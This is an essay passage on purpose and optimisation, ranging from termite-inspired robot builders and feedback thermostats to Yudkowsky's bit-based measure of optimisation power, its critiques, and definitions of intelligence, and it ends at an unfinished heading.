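In *Designing collective behavior in a termite-inspired robot construction team* (*Science*, 2014), Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal presented a system that takes a structure specified by a user and works out rules for small climbing robots that guarantee they will build it. Biologists usually work in the other direction, starting with the rules insects follow and asking what the insects will build. The researchers demonstrated the system with three robots that carried foam bricks.

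The main difficulty is laying the bricks in the right order. A robot can climb only one brick's height at a time and cannot lower a brick into a gap between two others, so a brick laid too early can leave a space that no robot can fill. The system avoids this with safety checks and one-way traffic rules between neighbouring grid positions. Werfel told Live Science that before placing a brick, a robot compares where bricks are around it with where they should be, and checks that certain conditions hold. The robots have no information about which others are working, and the rest carry on if one breaks, according to the Wyss Institute at Harvard, which took part in the project.

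No robot keeps track of the whole structure as it grows or assigns work to the others, and in that sense the robots have no plan of the whole, as people often say. But their instructions specify where bricks should go, and the system worked these out from a complete design. The robots' direction is borrowed, in the sense used earlier, because the user represented the castle or pyramid before any robot moved. A mind was therefore involved in producing the order, although no robot needed one.

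Termites also follow rules, but as far as biologists know, nobody derived those rules from a plan of the mound. Natural selection acts on building behaviour through the structures it produces. A colony whose workers happened to build a better-ventilated mound was more likely to produce new colonies with similar habits. Many past mounds have therefore influenced which genes termites carry today, although those genes contain no plan of the finished mound.

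Someone who saw only the local rules might not be able to tell whether a designer or natural selection produced them. Someone watching a robot lay bricks could correctly conclude that the robot was not coordinating the work, but would be wrong to conclude that nobody had designed the castle. Likewise, showing that termites have no plan does not by itself refute Aquinas or Le Clerc, who expected the instruments of a mind to work without understanding. The case against a designer of termites depends on the evidence for natural selection.

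### Dennett's termites and Gaudí

The philosopher Daniel Dennett often showed a picture of a termite mound next to one of the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church that Antoni Gaudí designed. The two structures look remarkably alike. In an interview excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), Dennett says that Gaudí was a boss who thought the church out in advance. The termites had no boss, and none of them understood what they were building.

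Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". A termite colony reliably builds a mound that works, but nothing in the colony comprehends why it works. He also described natural selection as "breathtakingly competent" but without any understanding. He thought comprehension came late in the history of life and arose from simpler competences.

Dennett also drew from this the rule that we should not attribute comprehension to an animal if we can explain its behavior without it. In 1991 the primatologist Frans de Waal had argued nearly the opposite, that when chimpanzees behave socially as we do, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes are at work. Dennett agreed that this assumption was the simplest, and attractive, but thought we should set it aside because competence without comprehension is so common in nature.

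De Waal's argument has some force for chimpanzees. They are our close relatives, so explaining the same behaviour differently in each species means supposing that evolution produced it in two ways. The argument gives no support to attributing plans to termites. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and did not build, so building evolved separately in termites and humans.

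Dennett's rule is also too easy to satisfy if any explanation will do. Someone with a record of everything Gaudí did at work could write a long list of rules that produced exactly those movements, and then claim that he comprehended nothing. A better test is what a builder does in a situation the rules do not cover. Smith's wasp did badly on that test, whereas an architect who found a hole in a wall would normally know what to do.

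The contrast between the two buildings is less sharp than the pictures suggest. Gaudí died in 1926 with most of the church unbuilt, and later architects had to work from what already stood and from his surviving drawings and models. For another church, he hung weighted strings from a ceiling and turned their curves upside down to find good shapes for arches, so he did not have to calculate them. But he used the strings because he expected arches of that shape to stand up, and there is no evidence that termites have such expectations.

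### Thermostats and torpedoes

Termites produce an orderly whole that none of them aims at. A thermostat keeps a room at a definite temperature, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the heater on if the room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. This is negative feedback, in which a device responds to the difference between the actual state and the target by reducing it. *The Things We Do* mentions an early example, an oil lamp from the third century BC that kept its own oil at the right level.

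A heater that works harder the colder the room gets makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose the room loses heat at a rate k(T − T₀), where T is its temperature and T₀ is the temperature outside. The heater supplies heat at a rate g(T* − T), where T* is the target. The room settles where the two are equal:

T = (kT₀ + gT*) / (k + g)

If the target is 20°C, the outside temperature is 0°C and g is nine times k, the room settles at 18°C. If the outside temperature falls to −10°C, the room cools only to 17°C. If the heater had stayed at its earlier output, the room would have cooled to 8°C. A larger g brings the room closer to 20°C, but if the thermometer reacts slowly, the heater may stay on too long, then off too long, making the temperature swing back and forth.

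In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used negative feedback to define purpose without mentioning minds. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of the mathematician Norbert Wiener's wartime work with Julian Bigelow on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft. Its definitions cover only what an object does in relation to its surroundings, not how it works inside.

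"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. Although people make clocks for a purpose, a clock is not purposeful because the movement of its hands has no final condition to reach. The paper calls purposeful behaviour teleological when the remaining error controls it through negative feedback.

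They were not entirely consistent about whether purpose always involves feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but also gave the example of a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they used "feedback" both for a signal from the goal that only starts the movement and for signals that keep correcting it.

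The definition avoids the old worry about the future acting on the past, since the torpedo responds to its present error and not to the later explosion. Rosenblueth and colleagues also used it to propose that the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, mainly controls the feedback involved in purposeful movement, because damage to it can cause errors similar to those of a machine with badly adjusted feedback. Such a machine overshoots its target, turns back and overshoots further, and some patients with cerebellar damage have a hand that swings more and more widely as they lift a glass to their mouth.

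### Too many purposes

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought this account counted far too many things as purposeful. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that even its definition of behaviour is too broad. It counts as behaviour any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object would be behaving if other things moved around it. He also argued that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without bringing in human purposes. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a tree has reached a definite position relative to the tree, but most people would not say it was trying to get there.

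In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car that follows a man down the road as if to run him over. They said that our analysis of the car's behaviour would be essentially the same whether a person or a machine was driving. That is reasonable for the man trying to avoid the car, but a jury deciding who was responsible would want to know whether a person was driving. Nahas points out that they also called some passive objects purposeful, including a compass needle. They thereby accepted much of the breadth Taylor had criticized in their use of the term.

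Taylor also objected that the definition leaves out some clear cases of purpose. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, but if there is no Grail, they cannot reach any position relative to it or receive signals from it. The search seems to depend on something in the knights, such as an idea of the Grail, and the definition deliberately ignores what is inside them.

The definition is hard to narrow without excluding things that should count. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several attempts against pendulums, which settle at their lowest point much as Nagel's marble settles in its bowl. To exclude such cases, Nagel required that independent variables govern the system. But a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature meets this condition, since gravity and temperature are independent, and it is still not pursuing anything.

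A definition of goal-directedness could require two independent forces that each restore the system to its goal, as the kidneys and muscles both help to control the water in the blood. Bedau replies that a steel pendulum above a magnet also has two such forces, gravity and magnetism. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Bedau concludes that the problem lies in trying to define goals without referring to what is good or valuable.

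In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk defends the negative-feedback account of purpose against Taylor and uses evolution to explain how natural feedback systems arose. He adds that evolution itself is not such a system. That seems right, because natural selection has no target to compare a population with. Natural selection could produce an animal that keeps its blood at a steady temperature without working like a thermostat itself.

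A thermostat comes close to meeting the definition of a mind used here, since its dial represents a temperature that the room may not have reached. But it does not use that representation to choose between actions by their likely effects. If someone connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would turn on the cooling whenever the room was too cold and leave it on as the room got colder. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly distinguished an amoeba, which simply follows a source, from a cat, which runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

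## Measuring how strongly a process steers outcomes

Thermostats, termite colonies and masons work very differently, but each produces results that would rarely happen by accident. Yudkowsky proposed using that rarity to measure how strongly a process steers outcomes. The measure doesn't depend on how the process works, so it applies equally to a builder, a machine and natural selection.

### A score in bits

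Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts by ranking the possible outcomes according to what the process aims at, or seems to. We then count the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and convert the fraction into bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ ( |{x′ in X : x′ ≥ x}| / |X| )

OP stands for optimisation power, X is the set of possible outcomes, and x is the outcome that happened. The expression x′ ≥ x means that x′ ranks at least as high as x, and the vertical bars give the size of a set. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and 2/8 is 1/4. Each further bit halves the fraction, so 20 bits is about one in a million.

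There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to stack ten stones of different weights. Suppose the best order runs from the heaviest stone at the bottom to the lightest at the top. Reaching it scores log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits. If we rank the orders by how many swaps of neighbouring stones would put them right, nine orders are one swap away. Each of these scores log₂(3,628,800/10), or about 18.5 bits, because ten orders are at least as good, counting the nine and the best one.

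A mason could reach the best order by comparing the stones and planning the stack. A shaking tray could reach it if the shaking happened to make heavier stones sink. Someone could also stack the stones at random repeatedly until the order was right, which would take about seven years on average at one stack a minute. All three processes score 21.8 bits, so we can't tell from the score whether a mind planned the order.

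Scores for separate tasks add up, so two perfect stacks score 43.6 bits. A program that sorts a hundred heaps scores about 2,179 bits, even though its programmer solved the problem only once. Yudkowsky similarly notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue made a one-time effort, while the machine has to find good moves in every game.

Dividing by the number of outcomes treats them all as equally likely, and it doesn't work if there are infinitely many. The general version uses a baseline measure P, which gives the probability of each outcome without any optimisation:

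OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

### What a high score is evidence for

Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimising process, because they would be very surprising without one. In an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), he says this reasoning often reminds audiences of creationism. He replies that natural selection, unlike shaking a box of atoms, can produce a rabbit. A high score is therefore evidence against chance, but it doesn't show whether a mind or natural selection produced the result.

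A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the score alone is not enough even to rule out chance. The score comes from a tail probability, the probability of doing at least this well by chance. Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual outcome was with and without an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance does at least that well only once in 1,024 times.

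A near miss in stacking the stones scores 18.5 bits regardless of how often the mason makes that kind of mistake, but the mason's error rate determines whether a near miss is more probable with the mason or by chance. Chance produces one of the nine near misses about once in 403,200 stacks. If the mason produces one once in a hundred stacks, a near miss is about 4,000 times more probable with the mason than by chance. If the mason produces one only once in a billion stacks, it is about 2,500 times more probable by chance.

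The commenter agreed that the inference works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Each extra bit then roughly doubles the odds in favour of an optimiser. That assumption may be fair when we know nothing about the optimiser, but we know that masons usually finish what they build.

### Rankings chosen after the fact

Jumbled stones also score 21.8 bits if we decide afterwards to rank their exact arrangement first. Likewise, any 30 coin flips produce one of about a billion sequences, and someone could insist that a mind wanted exactly that one. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that unless we limit which preferences we consider likely, we might explain any behaviour as optimising something.

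Yudkowsky's answer is that assuming an optimiser is justified only if it shortens our description of what we observe. Listing 30 random flips takes 30 bits. If we say that a mind wanted that sequence, we still need 30 bits to specify the sequence, plus a few more to mention the mind. "Heaviest at the bottom" is a much shorter goal. If it takes, say, 15 bits to state this goal and add that something reliably achieves it, we save about 7 bits on one sorted stack and more than 2,000 on a hundred.

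An arbitrary goal can also shorten the description if the same result recurs. When a hundred heaps all turn up in the same odd order, we can specify the order once instead of a hundred times.

But a shorter description doesn't always need to mention a goal. We could say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, but "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation. The coin fails this test, and so does the shaking tray, because "heavy stones sink" describes everything it does.

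Talking about goals is useful when we can predict the result but not the steps. An ordinary player facing Deep Blue could be confident of losing without being able to predict the machine's moves. With a billiards shot, by contrast, we normally have to work out the collisions to tell where the balls will stop.

Yudkowsky accepts that this test depends on who applies it. A mind that could calculate every event in a mason's brain would not need to mention what the mason wanted. So the test shows when it is useful to take the intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and goals. It may not show whether the thing really has goals.

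Sometimes we have a suitable ranking before we look at the result. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with flexible superconducting cables that carry large currents at high temperatures. Engineers already know what makes a good cable, so they could recognise an excellent one without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for. We can also judge a tooth by how well it chews, a standard nobody made up to fit one particular tooth.

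### The baseline and the list of outcomes

The mason's stack scores 21.8 bits against a baseline of random stacking. If the stones were in a shaken tray that would have sorted them half the time anyway, the same stack would score only 1 bit against that baseline. The formula doesn't determine which baseline to use, so someone has to decide whether the shaking is part of the background or part of the optimisation.

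*Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), explains why it is hard to construct a baseline for measuring how strongly a process steers outcomes. It borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict the turns, but he expects to arrive. The obvious baseline is a driver who turns at random. To construct it, we have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else we know, which requires having already identified the friend as an agent. The essay concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

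People also tend to use their own abilities as a baseline. Yudkowsky notes that they give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that someone who knew everything would be surprised by nothing, and so would never find an optimiser. Another replied that the measure is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, whatever we now believe. That answers the objection, but it makes the score depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the optimiser. We can check that judgement for the stones by stacking them at random many times, but we cannot check it for the history of life on Earth.

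The score also depends on which outcomes we list. If we list only "sorted", "one swap away" and "jumbled" and count them equally, the perfect stack scores about 1.6 bits. If we add all the ways ten stones could lie scattered on the ground, even a badly ordered stack scores highly. We could restore the original 21.8 bits with a baseline that gives "jumbled" nearly all the probability, but then we would need to know the probabilities instead of just counting outcomes.

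We also have to choose when to measure the outcome. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) finds no generally natural time at which to judge a process that keeps running. A stack that is perfect for a minute and then collapses gets a high score if we measure it during that minute and a very low one after the collapse.

### The cost of the search

Blind restacking takes years and the tray might take seconds, but the score doesn't account for time. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, is usually the best method if the number of attempts, time and resources don't count.

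Someone with a balance and a good plan can always put ten stones in order with 22 weighings. No method can guarantee fewer, because each weighing has two possible results, and 21 weighings can distinguish only about 2.1 million of the 3.6 million possible orders. The 21.8 bits are therefore roughly the number of yes-or-no answers a well-informed search needs, whereas the blind restacker needs 3.6 million attempts on average.

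Another commenter compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak among many. If the two landscapes are the same size, both summits score the same because they are equally rare, though the second search seems to take more skill. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on the searcher, since one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds at once. He preferred to measure the result first and account for effort separately, by dividing power by the resources used.

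Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, build the cost of the search into the score itself:

K = log₁₀ (τ_blind / τ_agent)

τ_blind is the average amount of resources used to reach the goal by random moves, and τ_agent is the average amount used by the system in question. If each restacking counts as one unit, the blind restacker scores 0, and a mason who needs 36 attempts scores about 5, because the blind restacker needs about 100,000 times as many. One unit of K is about 3.3 bits.

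Chis-Ciure and Levin applied K to an amoeba following a chemical trail and to flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium. They estimated that these organisms search between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficiently than chance. The larger figure depends heavily on how many possibilities the model includes, and it doesn't count the evolutionary search that gave the worm this ability.

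K still depends on a baseline, and Chis-Ciure and Levin say it is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random search used for comparison. That search has to face the same constraints as the organism and use the same resources for each step. They treat K as a measure of intelligence, but a high K doesn't show that a process has a mind any more than a high score on Yudkowsky's measure does, since a tray that sorts the stones in a few low-energy shakes would have a higher K than the mason.

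*The Agent Capability Problem* (2025) also considers the resources an agent has. It counts a problem as solvable if these cover the expected needs of the best way to gather information. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, its measure of initial uncertainty is how unsure we are whether a given candidate is acceptable, which is greatest when half of the candidates are. For the ten stones, this is only about six millionths of a bit, since a random stack is almost certainly wrong. So a rare target scores high on Yudkowsky's measure but involves very little uncertainty of this kind.

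### Counting how much better an outcome is

A ranking shows which outcomes are better, but not by how much. This makes it hard to compare agents whose results vary. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes two such agents. One reaches the best outcome half the time and the third-best otherwise, while the other reaches the second-best 99 per cent of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. The ranking alone doesn't settle which does better on average.

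Averaging the bits sometimes gives odd results. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has a value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and the best has an average value of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits. Doing nothing also gets a positive score, averaging 0.72 bits across the three outcomes.

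The measure sought in the two 2023 posts therefore uses a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. These numbers have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a good measure shouldn't change if we multiply every utility by ten or add five to each.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the share of outcomes with a share of utility. It measures every utility from the worst possible outcome, then calculates what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The post rejects this measure because it is sensitive to the worst outcome, even one that has no chance of happening. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, the best scores 0.93 bits, but adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises that to 1.58. The post says such additions can make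 the score as low as we like, but its own formula shows that they raise it towards Yudkowsky's. The objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score in either direction. The measure also gives the second-best of three outcomes a score of zero, however close it is to the best.

Another approach, from the AI researcher John Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximising expected utility then means minimising the average length of a message reporting the outcome, in a code suited to those probabilities. The lengths are in bits, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that one extra unit of utility always shortens the message by one bit. Multiplying all the utilities by ten also multiplies the number of bits saved by ten, so the measure has no fixed scale.

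### An impossibility result, nearly

*Optimisation Measures* lists what a satisfactory measure should do. Let p be the default probabilities of a finite set of outcomes, pₐ and p_b the probabilities after actions a and b, and u the utility function. E stands for an average under the probabilities in its subscript. The conditions on OP(p, pₐ, u) are:

1. Continuity: the score never jumps when p, pₐ or u changes smoothly.
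2. Scaling: multiplying u by a positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Translation: adding a constant to u doesn't change the score.
4. Zero for no change: if E_pₐ(u) = E_p(u), the score is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: if E_pₐ(u) > E_p_b(u), then a scores higher than b.
6. Convex-linearity: choosing a with probability λ and b otherwise scores λ times a's score plus (1 − λ) times b's.
7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

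The last condition is informal. An interesting measure would tell us something that we couldn't easily see from the utilities themselves. The theorem is that a measure satisfies conditions 1 to 6 if and only if

OP(p, pₐ, u) = E_pₐ[v], with v = rep(p, [u]) and E_p[v] = 0

Here [u] is the family of all utility functions we can get from u by positive scaling and translation, and rep is a continuous rule that picks one member, v, of that family. So any such measure is just expected utility, with zero set at the default and some choice of unit.

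In the main step of the proof, condition 6 makes the score of an action an average of scores for single outcomes. Condition 5 requires those scores to rank all gambles exactly as u does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the scores are u, possibly with a different zero and unit.

For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst utilities. If the best utility is 10, the worst is 0, and an action raises the expected utility from 4 to 7, the action scores 0.3. This score is sensible, but it adds no information for anyone who already knows the utilities.

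This does not quite prove that all seven conditions conflict, because a cleverly chosen unit might still be interesting. *Optimisation Measures* calls the theorem "moderately strong evidence" that they do. The conditions strictly contradict each other if we allow a utility function that values every outcome equally. By condition 2, shrinking u towards zero must leave the score unchanged, but at zero condition 4 makes every action score 0. Continuity would then force every score to be 0, which breaks condition 5. The theorem is therefore useful only if we exclude such functions.

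Yudkowsky's measure satisfies conditions 2, 3 and 6 but fails 1, 4 and 5. A proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant gives up only condition 6. It defines the optimisation in an action as the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would do at least as well:

OP(p, pₐ, u) = min D(p ‖ p′), over all p′ with E_p′(u) ≥ E_pₐ(u)

D(p ‖ p′) is the sum of p(x) log₂ [p(x)/p′(x)] over all outcomes. Hledík and colleagues applied the same measure of distance to natural selection. If an action makes things worse, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would repair the loss. Only useful disturbance counts, so a mason who also paints the stones scores no higher.

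If a wall stands half the time by default and a mason raises this to 90 per cent, the score is about 0.74 bits. It rises to 2.3 bits at 99 per cent and is infinite at 100 per cent. Reversing p and p′ in D would give certain success a finite score of 1 bit for this wall and 21.8 bits for the ten stones. Because condition 6 fails, we can no longer score each outcome separately and take the average. The measure is therefore more suitable for comparing masons than for assessing a single sorted stack that someone has found.

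A mathematical theory of optimisation may not need a particular unit. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what happens when an AI system strongly optimises an imperfect copy of human values in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They call a process an optimiser if it changes nothing at power k = 0, the expected value of its target never falls as k grows, and its results approach the best possible as k goes to infinity.

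The scale of k is otherwise arbitrary. One optimiser in the paper multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(k × value) and rescales the total to 1. If the perfect stack is worth 1 and every other order 0, that optimiser sorts the stones half the time when k is about 15.1. Another always produces the best outcome at any k above zero. The arbitrary scale doesn't affect the paper's results, which concern only what happens as k grows without limit, but it means we cannot use k to judge which of two real processes is more powerful.

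## What intelligence adds to power

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people reach goals that would be very unlikely by chance. He wasn't sure what distinguished them from what Yudkowsky was measuring. A rich ruler who has a palace built without knowing how to lay bricks would score a huge number of bits by Yudkowsky's measure.

Another commenter answered that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from the skill of the engineers who designed it. That describes the ruler and his masons well, but money also buys things that take little intelligence from anyone, such as more stone or another attempt after the first building collapses.

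Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a raw number of bits. "Efficient" is meant to exclude the ruler, who succeeds by spending more. "Cross-domain" excludes the tray that sorts stones when someone shakes it, because the tray works quickly and uses few resources but can't do anything else.

### The price of a sorted stack

A perfect stack of ten stones scores 21.8 bits however it came about, but the cost varies enormously:

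| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Stack all ten at random until the order is right | 3,628,800 stacks |
| Fill one place at a time, setting rejected stones aside until the right one turns up | 32.5 tests |
| Judge the stones by eye and put each where it belongs | 10 placements |

The middle figure is the sum of the average number of tests needed for each place. With k stones left, the right one is equally likely to come up on any try, so finding it takes (k + 1)/2 tests on average. That is 5.5 tests for the first place, 5 for the next, and so on down to 1 for the last. The method needs a way to check whether a single stone is in its proper place, just as Dawkins's program needed a way to recognise partial successes.

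It also needs a record of failures. If rejected stones go back on the heap and may come up again, each place takes k tests on average and the total rises to 55. Natural selection is more like this version, because nothing records harmful mutations and the same ones recur generation after generation.

The mason can tell where a stone belongs without putting it there. But the figure of ten placements doesn't include the time he spends looking at the stones or the years he spent learning to judge them. Suppose his training took as much effort as 100,000 placements. He saves 22.5 placements per heap compared with testing stones one by one, so he would have to work through about 4,400 heaps before his training saved effort overall.

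### Which resources count?

Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's suggestion to measure intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By this measure, if two agents are equally effective, the one that needs less time and computation is more intelligent.

Hanson thought simple division made little sense. He proposed what economists call a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on all its inputs and features. We could then ask how much a little more of each input would increase the output, though we would still have to decide which features to call intelligence.

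In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that division was naive. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per step, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably better designed. A comparison with blind search supports him. The best of T random tries typically scores about log₂ T bits. If each try takes one step, a trillion tries reach about 40 bits, so the 40-bit mind does no better than blind search. Two trillion tries reach only about 41 bits, so the 80-bit mind beats blind search by about 39 bits with the same number of steps.

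Yudkowsky was not convinced that a production function would do better. It works well when units of input and output are interchangeable, but a second copy of an essay adds almost nothing to the first. Economists can compare unlike things by their market prices, but then the measurement relies on the judgement of whoever set the prices. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs would then have no ranking, such as two masons, one quicker with ten stones and the other with a thousand.

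A commenter on the same essay defined a resource as something that can serve several goals, but that we can't use for one goal without giving up its use for another. Stone, money and labourers' time all qualify. So does much of a ruler's authority, because masons he has ordered to build a palace can't build a bridge that week. A mason's skill at judging weight does not qualify, because using it on one heap leaves it just as good for the next. I think this is the best available answer to Hanson, because it gives a reason for counting money as a means and skill as part of intelligence.

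### Which domains count?

If we wanted the lightest stone at the bottom, the mason would reverse his stack, but the heavy stones in the tray would still sink. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about animals. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds. People can look at both and learn to build either.

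No mind can do well in every possible domain, as Wolpert and Macready's theorem showed for search methods, so a definition has to say which ones matter. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a precise answer in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it as

Υ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) V(μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, and ℓ(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and every ten bits of additional program length reduces an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

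Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. The score also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a contrived choice of language can put almost any agent near the top or bottom of the scale. Nor does the score measure the resources an agent uses, so an agent that used enormous amounts of them to try everything could still score well.

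A domain should not be too narrow either. Yudkowsky points out that taking an opponent's queen off the board by hand is illegal in chess but may be a creative solution in a real conflict. A chess program that plays brilliantly still cannot stop someone from unplugging it. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes the ability to act outside the game.

### Searching the world and searching a model

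In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), Wentworth uses a pile of rocks to explain what a thinker like the mason gains. Suppose we want the heaviest rock that does not exceed a reference weight. We could take each rock to a balance, throw it away if it outweighs the reference, and otherwise keep it if it is heavier than the best so far. Or we could weigh all the rocks on a scale, record the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on the numbers. In Wentworth's terms, the first method searches the territory, which is the world itself, and the second searches a map, which is a model of the world. After searching the map, we still have to find the right rock in the pile.

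The main advantage of a map is that we can make it before we know what we will need it for, and then use it repeatedly. Once we have sorted a list of a thousand weights, we can find the best match for any new reference in about ten comparisons, while starting again with the balance would take a thousand or more. We can also use the list to find the lightest rock, or to work out which rocks add up to a given load. The mason's training is useful for the same reason.

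Searching the world directly requires fewer assumptions than searching a map of it. A list of rock weights may mislead if the scale drifts, someone mistypes a number, or the labels fall off the rocks. A mason who judges weight by eye will put a block of pumice near the bottom of the stack because it looks heavy, and will discover his mistake only by lifting it. A map also has to record the properties that matter to the task. One reader of Wentworth's post noted that a list of weights doesn't help if the task is to find the most beautiful rock.

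In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes selection processes from control processes. A selection process can try many options, score each one and keep the best, so failed attempts don't matter. A control process can follow only one path, so every step matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot try many paths and then choose the one that hit.

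We can measure a selection process better than a control process, because we can list the options and compare the winner with one picked at random. For control, we have to imagine what else might have happened, so the baseline depends much more on judgement.

Wentworth thinks his own distinction is usually what people are after when they contrast selection with control. But the two come apart in some cases, including natural selection:

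| | Tries and compares many options | Takes a single course |
|---|---|---|
| Acts directly on the world | Natural selection, random restacking | Thermostat |
| Uses a model | Chess program choosing a move | Missile that calculates where its target will be |

The missile in the last cell has a simple model of its target's movement but calculates its course with a formula, without comparing plans. Demski wasn't sure whether real missiles work this way. The chess program belongs in more than one cell because it searches thousands of positions in its model but has only one game to play. Demski says the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

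Similarly, an architect can sketch a dozen houses and discard eleven, using only some paper, before the client pays to build one. But the sketches are only as good as the architect's understanding of buildings. An architect who doesn't realize that a wall is too weak for a heavy roof won't see the flaw in the plan until the wall gives way.

Several readers doubted that Wentworth's distinction was sharp. One observed that a map is also part of the world, so the difference might be only in where the information is. Others thought it was a matter of degree. For example, someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park alternates between checking a phone and looking around. That is true, but there is still a practical difference, because ruling out a bad route on the phone takes a few seconds of attention, which is much less effort than walking it.

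### Powerful but stupid

Yudkowsky counts both natural selection and human intelligence as powerful optimising processes. In *An Alien God*, he even says theologians who argued for a creator were closer to the truth than people who thought mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts.

Natural selection does well on breadth, having produced bees, beavers, wings, venom and immune systems. Its results also accumulate. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* contrasts this with a cat's brain, which learns throughout the cat's life but loses what it has learned when the cat dies.

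Natural selection is very inefficient. Yudkowsky says a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. He calls it stupid by human standards because it has to run every experiment on real organisms. He estimates that it had 3.85 billion years and the chance to run 10⁴⁴ experiments, and that human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would have produced far better designs.

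Evolution need not be clever to have made human beings, just as Deep Blue's programmers didn't need to be better at chess than Deep Blue. But comparing evolution with engineers somewhat favors the engineers, since they start with brains that natural selection took billions of years to produce. If we count a mason's apprenticeship as part of the effort behind his work, it is hard to say why we shouldn't count the evolution of his eyes. Yudkowsky's comparison still holds for the next design, because the brains already exist and having produced them doesn't make selection more efficient.

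Trial and error can also beat thinking when models are poor. In 1993 the chemists Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold wanted an enzyme that would work in a solvent that normally disables it. Nobody understood proteins well enough to calculate the necessary changes, so Chen and Arnold made random mutations, kept the variants that worked best and repeated the process. The final enzyme was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original. Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this method, called directed evolution. The chemists supplied the goal and the test, but they left the search to mutation and selection because that process could find the answer better than they could.

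### Can evolution learn?

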